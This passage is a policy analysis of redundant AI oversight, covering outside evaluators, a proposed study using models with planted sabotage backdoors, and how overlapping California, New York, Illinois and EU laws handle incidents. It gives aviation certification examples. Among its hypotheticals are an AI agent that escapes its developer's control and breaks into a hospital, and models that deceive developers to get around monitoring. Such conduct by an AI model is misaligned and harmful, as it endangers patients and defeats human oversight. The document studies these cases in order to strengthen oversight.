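There is little direct evidence that this has happened. OpenAI said that outside tests of its 2025 model GPT-5 supplemented those it ran under its own safety policy. In its survey response published by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI called such tests "an additional layer of validation". These statements show that OpenAI used the tests as evidence, but not that it would have delayed a release or kept stronger safeguards without them.

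The embedded assessments could have more influence on such decisions. OpenAI says they complement its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. If the assessments become a standard part of these arguments, people could check whether a good result led OpenAI to relax another safeguard.

The new evaluators could speed up or slow down AI development. CNA reports that AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing down. If a developer would have slowed down without the evaluators, keeping up its pace because of them is overcompensation, though it might be justified. Amodei instead wanted embedded evaluators to help companies verify one another's promises to limit their pace, which would make a slowdown easier.

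Developers have also held back models despite having outside evaluators. Anthropic initially gave only a small group of partners access to its Mythos model and had added another 150 organizations by early June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). After the breaches that summer, OpenAI shut down an experimental model and Anthropic paused some training. These decisions count against the idea that outside testing makes developers ignore danger, but they are weak evidence about less obvious risks, because caution is easier just after an accident than after a long series of clean tests.

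A law that reduces developers' liability can make overcompensation worse. An earlier version of SB 813, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts in some lawsuits to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model. The person suing could still have won, but only by overcoming that presumption. Lawmakers removed the presumption. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case, so developers have less reason to treat a good audit as legal protection for a risky release.

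Mehta's proposal carries a similar risk. It would require stronger safeguards for models with fewer weighted hours of testing, so a developer could qualify for looser safeguards by adding evaluators. This makes sense if the extra testing is good. But if the evaluators put in less effort because there are more of them, the developer would give up real protection in exchange for testing that found very little.

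### A study with planted faults

No published study seems to measure how an AI overseer's effort changes when other overseers are added. The evidence from nurses, X-ray readers and students makes some shirking plausible, but AI overseers have different incentives and may give more weight to accuracy.

A developer and several evaluators could test this with planted faults. Researchers would train some versions of a model to misbehave in particular situations, for example by sabotaging code when a certain phrase appears. They would leave other versions without a planted fault so that they could also count false alarms. Mehta cites experiments in which planted deceptive behavior survived standard safety training, so it is possible to plant such faults in at least some models.

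For each version, the researchers would randomly assign the evaluators to one of four arrangements:

- One team tests the model and knows it is alone.
- Three teams test the model, but none knows about the others.
- Three teams test the model and know about one another, but can't see one another's results.
- Three teams test the model one after another, and each sees the earlier results.

All the teams would have the same access, time and pay. Comparing teams that know about the others with teams that don't would isolate the effect of that knowledge. The final arrangement would show whether seeing earlier results makes things worse. When three teams test the same version, researchers could also count the faults that all three miss.

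Such a study could detect severe shirking with a fairly small sample. If a team working alone finds 80% of faults, three teams would together do no better than that one team if each found only about 42%, as in the earlier example of three relaxed reviewers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large, researchers would need about 25 chances to find a fault under each of two arrangements. Detecting a drop to 65% would require about 140 chances per arrangement, even though that drop would raise the share of faults that all three teams miss from 0.8% to 4.3%. These estimates treat the results as independent, so a real study with only a few teams would need more chances.

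The researchers could repeat the study with a published score for each team to see whether individual accountability reduces any shirking. They could also ask the developer to record its planned release date and safeguards before and after it learns whether one team or three will test a model. If the developer loosened its plans when it expected more testers, before seeing any results, that would be good evidence of overcompensation.

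The teams would have to know that some models contained planted faults, which might make them unusually careful. Researchers could reduce this problem by mixing the altered models into ordinary work over a year. They would also need to isolate the altered models so that the study did not cause another breach. OpenAI and METR have already worked together on a stress test of OpenAI's monitoring, so a small version of the study should be feasible.

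## Gaps, conflicts and repeated demands among overlapping AI rules

Outside evaluators mostly work by agreement with AI developers, but developers also have legal duties, which overlap too. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed rules for companies that build the most advanced models, and a developer operating in all four places may have to follow all four sets. This is a form of redundancy, since one law may cover what another leaves out. But the rules can also fit together badly, even if every regulator works hard.

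### How overlapping rules go wrong

The trouble usually starts at a seam, a boundary between two overseers' responsibilities, where both can miss a matter or both can claim it. It takes three forms:

- **Gap:** nobody acts, because no rule covers the danger or because each overseer leaves it to another.
- **Conflict:** a developer that meets one demand breaches another.
- **Repeated demand:** a developer has to supply the same evidence twice.

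Gaps are probably more dangerous than conflicts or repeated demands, because a long list of rules can make people think someone has dealt with a problem that no rule covers. A conflict forces a developer to change its product, leave a market or break a law. A repeated demand wastes effort if the second overseer only files the evidence, but if that overseer examines it afresh, the repetition is the kind of overlap Landau defended.

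Fixing one problem can create another. If two agencies agree that only one of them will collect incident reports, developers write fewer reports, but incidents outside that agency's definition go unreported.

### Two sets of wiring for one aircraft

In one well-documented conflict, European regulators made Boeing redesign the wiring of the 747-400 although it satisfied an identically worded American rule. As Downer explains, the two sides had no shared measure of how much separation the wiring needed.

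According to GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1992), Boeing ended up with two versions of the aircraft. Wiring separated enough to satisfy the European regulators would presumably have satisfied the Americans too, but Boeing officials said it was cheaper to keep two designs than to put the European wiring in every aircraft. The conflict was mild because Boeing could comply with both regulators at extra cost.

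The regulators also disagreed about the floor of the upper deck. A new rule required such floors to withstand the loss of pressure from a 20-square-foot hole in the fuselage. The FAA did not apply the rule to the 747-400, because the plane had the same floor as an earlier model. European regulators did, and Boeing had to modify aircraft it had already delivered to Europe. Boeing officials estimated that late differences in interpretation raised the cost of producing the fleet by as much as $90 million.

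In May 1989 Boeing also had to spend about $500,000 on an 11-hour flight test of the same aircraft for European officials, although the FAA had already done similar tests and five of the planes were in commercial service.

Much of the expense came from discovering the differences late, so GAO recommended measures such as joint certification teams that could find them early. Regulators could also disagree about the meaning of phrases in AI laws, such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" in California's law and the EU's requirement to submit some reports "without undue delay". They could work through hypothetical cases together and publish their answers, so that developers don't have to guess what these phrases mean during an emergency.

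### What the four laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days. They must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months.

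The statute requires every frontier developer, including smaller ones, to report serious incidents within 15 days, but Davis Wright Tremaine's summary describes this as a duty of large developers. A small company that relied on the summary could fail to report an incident, which would create a gap in practice even though the law covers the company.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law instead only requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) says that SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits as well as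 safety plans and incident reports.

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore come under the EU's rules but not California's. Under the EU's rules, the developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can also restrict a model.

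A voluntary code of practice explains in more detail how to meet the EU's duties. Schwab and colleagues note that developers can cite the code as evidence of compliance, but following it does not create a legal presumption that they have complied. They also note that the EU's testing duty does not require outsiders to take part. A developer could therefore meet that duty and still need an independent auditor for Illinois.

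### One incident under four laws

Suppose all four laws are in force, and a large developer sells a model in all four places. An AI agent running on the model escapes its developer's control, breaks into a hospital's computers, copies patient records and locks staff out of some of them. The damage comes to $20 million, but at first nobody seems to be hurt.

In California, the developer would probably have nothing to report yet. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

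- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
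- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception do not count.

The break-in could fit the last description only if the agent had deceived its developer and the deception pointed to a much larger danger.

The EU would probably require a report straight away. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) summarizes the AI Act's serious incidents as those involving death, serious harm to health, serious property damage or violations of fundamental rights. The damage and the stolen records could both qualify. The developer would have to tell the European AI Office "without undue delay". A fixed deadline would be much easier to enforce. Schwab and colleagues argue that nobody can breach a duty that has no stated period, which seems too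 strong, since the Commission could still argue that several months was too long. The code of practice gives its signatories a staged schedule.

On 4 March the developer learns that a patient was injured because doctors could not open the right record. The incident is now a loss of control that caused an injury, so California's 15-day period begins. The developer has until 19 March to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services what happened, when, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. If the developer discovers that the agent still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as a police force or another public-safety agency, within 24 hours.

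New York and Illinois also require reports of critical safety incidents. The developer would have to check each state's definition and deadline, because a report to California does not automatically satisfy another state's requirement. It could easily end up writing four reports about the same event.

All four reports come from the developer, so they are not four independent checks. Suppose the developer fails to notice or report 30% of serious incidents, and each regulator independently overlooks the importance of 20% of the reports it receives. One regulator would recognize 56% of all serious incidents, and four together would recognize just under 70%. Adding more regulators could not raise the figure above 70%.

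SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services a source of information separate from developers by letting members of the public report incidents. It also protects some employees who disclose serious dangers. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. Making this review optional saves staff time, but the public's reports are the most likely to reveal an incident that the developer missed.

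The AI security breaches of 2026 injured nobody, so they would not have counted as critical safety incidents in California unless they met the test about deception or caused catastrophic harm. A comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act by Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that neither law requires developers to report near misses. Neither has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. Regulators could therefore learn very little from a long series of minor escapes before a serious one.

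### Letting one report serve several regulators

The three state laws contain interoperability clauses, which would let a developer satisfy some state duties by following a federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes how they work. A state agency first identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own rule. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal standard instead. The state treats the developer as complying as long as it follows that standard, and a breach of the standard also violates state law.

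The clauses that let developers follow a federal standard instead of state rules cover only incident reports in California and New York, but in Illinois they also cover safety plans and independent audits. A developer could stop writing separate incident reports for the three states only if a suitable federal standard existed and each state accepted it. Even then, the developer would have to follow separate state rules on other matters. Three agencies decide separately whether to accept a standard, so one might accept what another rejects.

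The clauses could make voluntary federal guidance binding on any developer that chose to rely on it. If all three states accepted a federal definition that left out a certain kind of incident, the clauses could also let developers stop reporting it to all three. A state could reduce this risk by accepting the federal form and deadline but keeping its own definition of what developers must report.

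Congress could go further through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute, and implied when a court infers it, for example because the state law conflicts with the federal one. Morrison Foerster thinks the interoperability clauses make implied preemption less likely, because they give states a way to ease tensions with federal law. The clauses would not protect a state law that Congress expressly overrode.

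The most important question about any federal bill, including the draft Great American AI Act, is whether it replaces the state duties it removes. A single federal incident report with a broad definition could serve the public better than three narrow state reports, but removing the state duties without replacing them would leave a gap where rules now overlap. California has also used preemption. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted from 2025 onwards on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which prevents a patchwork of rules within the state.

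Regulators could also leave the duties as they are and share the reports they receive. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests but lets officials pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

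If states shared developers' incident reports, regulators could notice when a developer told California about an incident but not New York, or described it differently to each, and ask why. But a break-in at the shared platform could expose every state's reports, and each state might read the reports less carefully if it expected another to analyze them. States could reduce the second risk by sharing developers' reports immediately but keeping their own conclusions private until each state had reached one.

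### Two studies of gaps in AI rules

Mumtaz and colleagues tried to measure how often AI incidents involve non-compliance with more than one set of rules. From a public database of 1,365 AI incidents, they selected 480 from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes, among other cases. They then searched the reports for signs of compliance with three frameworks: the EU's AI Act, the EU's data-protection law (the GDPR) and a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. They flagged 47 incidents, or 9.8%, as non-compliant under two or more frameworks.

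A flag does not mean that anyone broke the law. The team used automated keyword searches of public reports and did not check the results against experts' judgments. A company may have monitored its system properly without any journalist mentioning it. The sample also begins four years before the EU adopted the AI Act, and NIST's framework is voluntary. Only about nine incidents were flagged under the GDPR, so at least 38 of the 47 were flagged only under the AI Act and NIST's framework.

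The figures Mumtaz and colleagues report don't establish their conclusion that failures are systemic because the same incidents tend to escape several frameworks. In 77.1% of incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires, so many incidents that failed another framework would also have failed the AI Act by chance. For example, if 15% failed another framework and the two kinds of failure were unrelated, about 11.6% would fail both, which is more than the 9.8% they found.

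The study's most striking result has a similar weakness. Of the 24 incidents that companies detected through their own monitoring, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the rest. But the team counted how an incident was discovered as part of the evidence of monitoring, so incidents found by internal monitoring were almost bound to score better.

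The study also includes only incidents that happened, and not any that a second set of rules prevented, so it provides little evidence about whether overlapping rules work. Researchers would need to compare AI systems under one set of rules with similar systems under several, including systems that had no incidents.

Schwab and colleagues studied AI rules and found no enforcement powers at the national safety and evaluation institutes of ten countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland. The European AI Office was the only evaluation body that had such powers.

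An institute without such powers leaves a gap only if no regulator can act on its findings, which seems to be common. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions had a binding requirement in force for AI providers to report serious incidents. Of the 27 reporting provisions the team found, 19 specified no consequence for failing to report.

Separate AI rules can leave gaps between them, as in South Korea. Its binding law for AI developers creates no channel for reporting serious incidents, and the reporting provision is instead in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. Several other countries handle AI incidents through older reporting systems for cyberattacks, data breaches or financial crime, so an AI failure that involved none of these might not trigger a report, however much harm it did.

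These findings rest on firmer evidence than the 47 incidents, because the team read the original laws and policies instead of searching news reports for keywords. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction, and the researchers recorded a rule as absent only after completing a set search. But they used AI for much of the extraction, chose the jurisdictions deliberately instead of at random, and stopped on 30 July 2026. They also took some of their categories from the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU scored best. Most importantly, they studied written powers, so the findings don't show whether regulators use the powers they have, or whether institutes with no legal authority still persuade developers to delay releases.

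### A patchwork or a safety net

Critics call overlapping state laws a patchwork. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump objected that state-by-state regulation creates 50 different regimes and makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The concern about differing rules is reasonable, since the hospital example could require four reports. But the three state laws are far fewer than 50 regimes, and SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, which excludes most start-ups.

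Aircraft makers had similar complaints. Boeing carried out over 90 foreign certification projects for 12 designs that the FAA had approved since 1982, and many of these repeated earlier tests. An American industry group estimated that removing duplication and differences would save US manufacturers $800 million to $1 billion over ten years. GAO found that progress was slow because each regulator had its own legal duties and would have to give up some independence. At least 233 of the 267 significant differences that the FAA identified in the early 1980s still existed about a decade later.

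GAO's examples also include some of the best evidence in favor of overlap. In December 1990 European regulators told the American manufacturer Douglas that its new MD-11 did not do enough to limit the damage from an exploding engine, although the FAA had approved it the month before. They made Douglas reroute the hydraulic lines on aircraft for Europe. The demand was expensive and late, but this danger had already killed people in 1989, when an engine explosion disabled the hydraulics of a DC-10, the MD-11's predecessor.

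The FAA raised a similar objection to the European Airbus A340, saying that its design did too little to protect the fuel tanks from an exploding engine. Each regulator had found a possible weakness in an aircraft from the other side of the Atlantic. This may be because a second regulator brings a fresh view, or because regulators are stricter with foreign manufacturers. GAO's evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether either change prevented a crash.

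Relying on one regulator also has risks. Two fatal accidents involving the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, raised concerns about the FAA's oversight and led GAO to compare the US and European systems. The accidents do not prove that a fuller European review would have found the fault. A second regulator helps only when it examines something the first did not, or judges the same evidence independently. Before the Kegworth air crash, three regulators relied on the same engine tests and all missed the same problem.

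For AI, this favors letting developers send the same facts to every regulator, while each regulator decides for itself what they mean and which further tests to request. Different state laws can also serve as experiments, which Landau wanted. Singer and colleagues hope that California's experience will supply evidence for federal policy. Comparing Illinois, which requires audits, with California, which does not, could show whether audits find problems that developers' own reports leave out. The comparison would be difficult because the same large developers operate in both states, and an audit for Illinois could improve safety in California too.

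### Whether compliance displaces safety work

Repeated demands may take time away from making a product safer. Boeing officials told GAO that much of the money they spent on duplicate tests and late design changes would be better spent on research into human error, which they linked to over 70% of aircraft accidents. Airbus officials thought that repeating so much certification work led regulators to neglect matters such as operational safety. The Dutch authority spent about 10,000 staff hours certifying the Fokker-100, and the FAA then spent about 7,100 hours on its own certification.

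These figures show that duplication used a lot of time, but not that it harmed safety. The manufacturers had a financial interest in cutting the tests and might have kept the savings as profit. FAA officials, who had less to gain financially, also said better coordination would free resources for other safety issues. But GAO reported no case in which duplication had delayed a particular safety improvement, or in which a regulator had used the saved hours for more useful work.

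The evidence for AI developers is weaker still. Mumtaz and colleagues argue that unified incident reporting could reduce the compliance burden, but they did not measure that burden. Some compliance work is also safety work. A developer that tests a model because the EU requires it may find a danger, and writing a safety plan may reveal that nobody is responsible for part of it. Copying the same test results into another form does much less for safety. SB 53 avoids some of this copying by letting developers include the required information in a larger document, such as the system card they already publish.

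Losing staff time to reports is probably most serious during an emergency, because the people who understand the incident are also the ones who can stop it. Suppose a team of ten can work a total of 100 hours a day. If four regulators each want a different 25-hour report within two days, reporting takes half of the team's time. One shared report would take an eighth. The extra 75 hours would hardly matter if the team could spread them over several months. Regulators could therefore ask for a short common notice at first and leave their separate questions until the developer has contained the danger.

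Researchers could use New York's law to test whether paperwork displaces safety work. Before the law takes effect, developers could start recording how many hours their safety staff spend on new tests, on investigating incidents and on preparing documents for regulators. If the hours spent on documents then rose while the hours spent on tests and investigations fell, that would be evidence of displacement. Researchers would also need to check staff numbers and test results, since a company might hire more people to handle the paperwork, or find as many problems in fewer hours.
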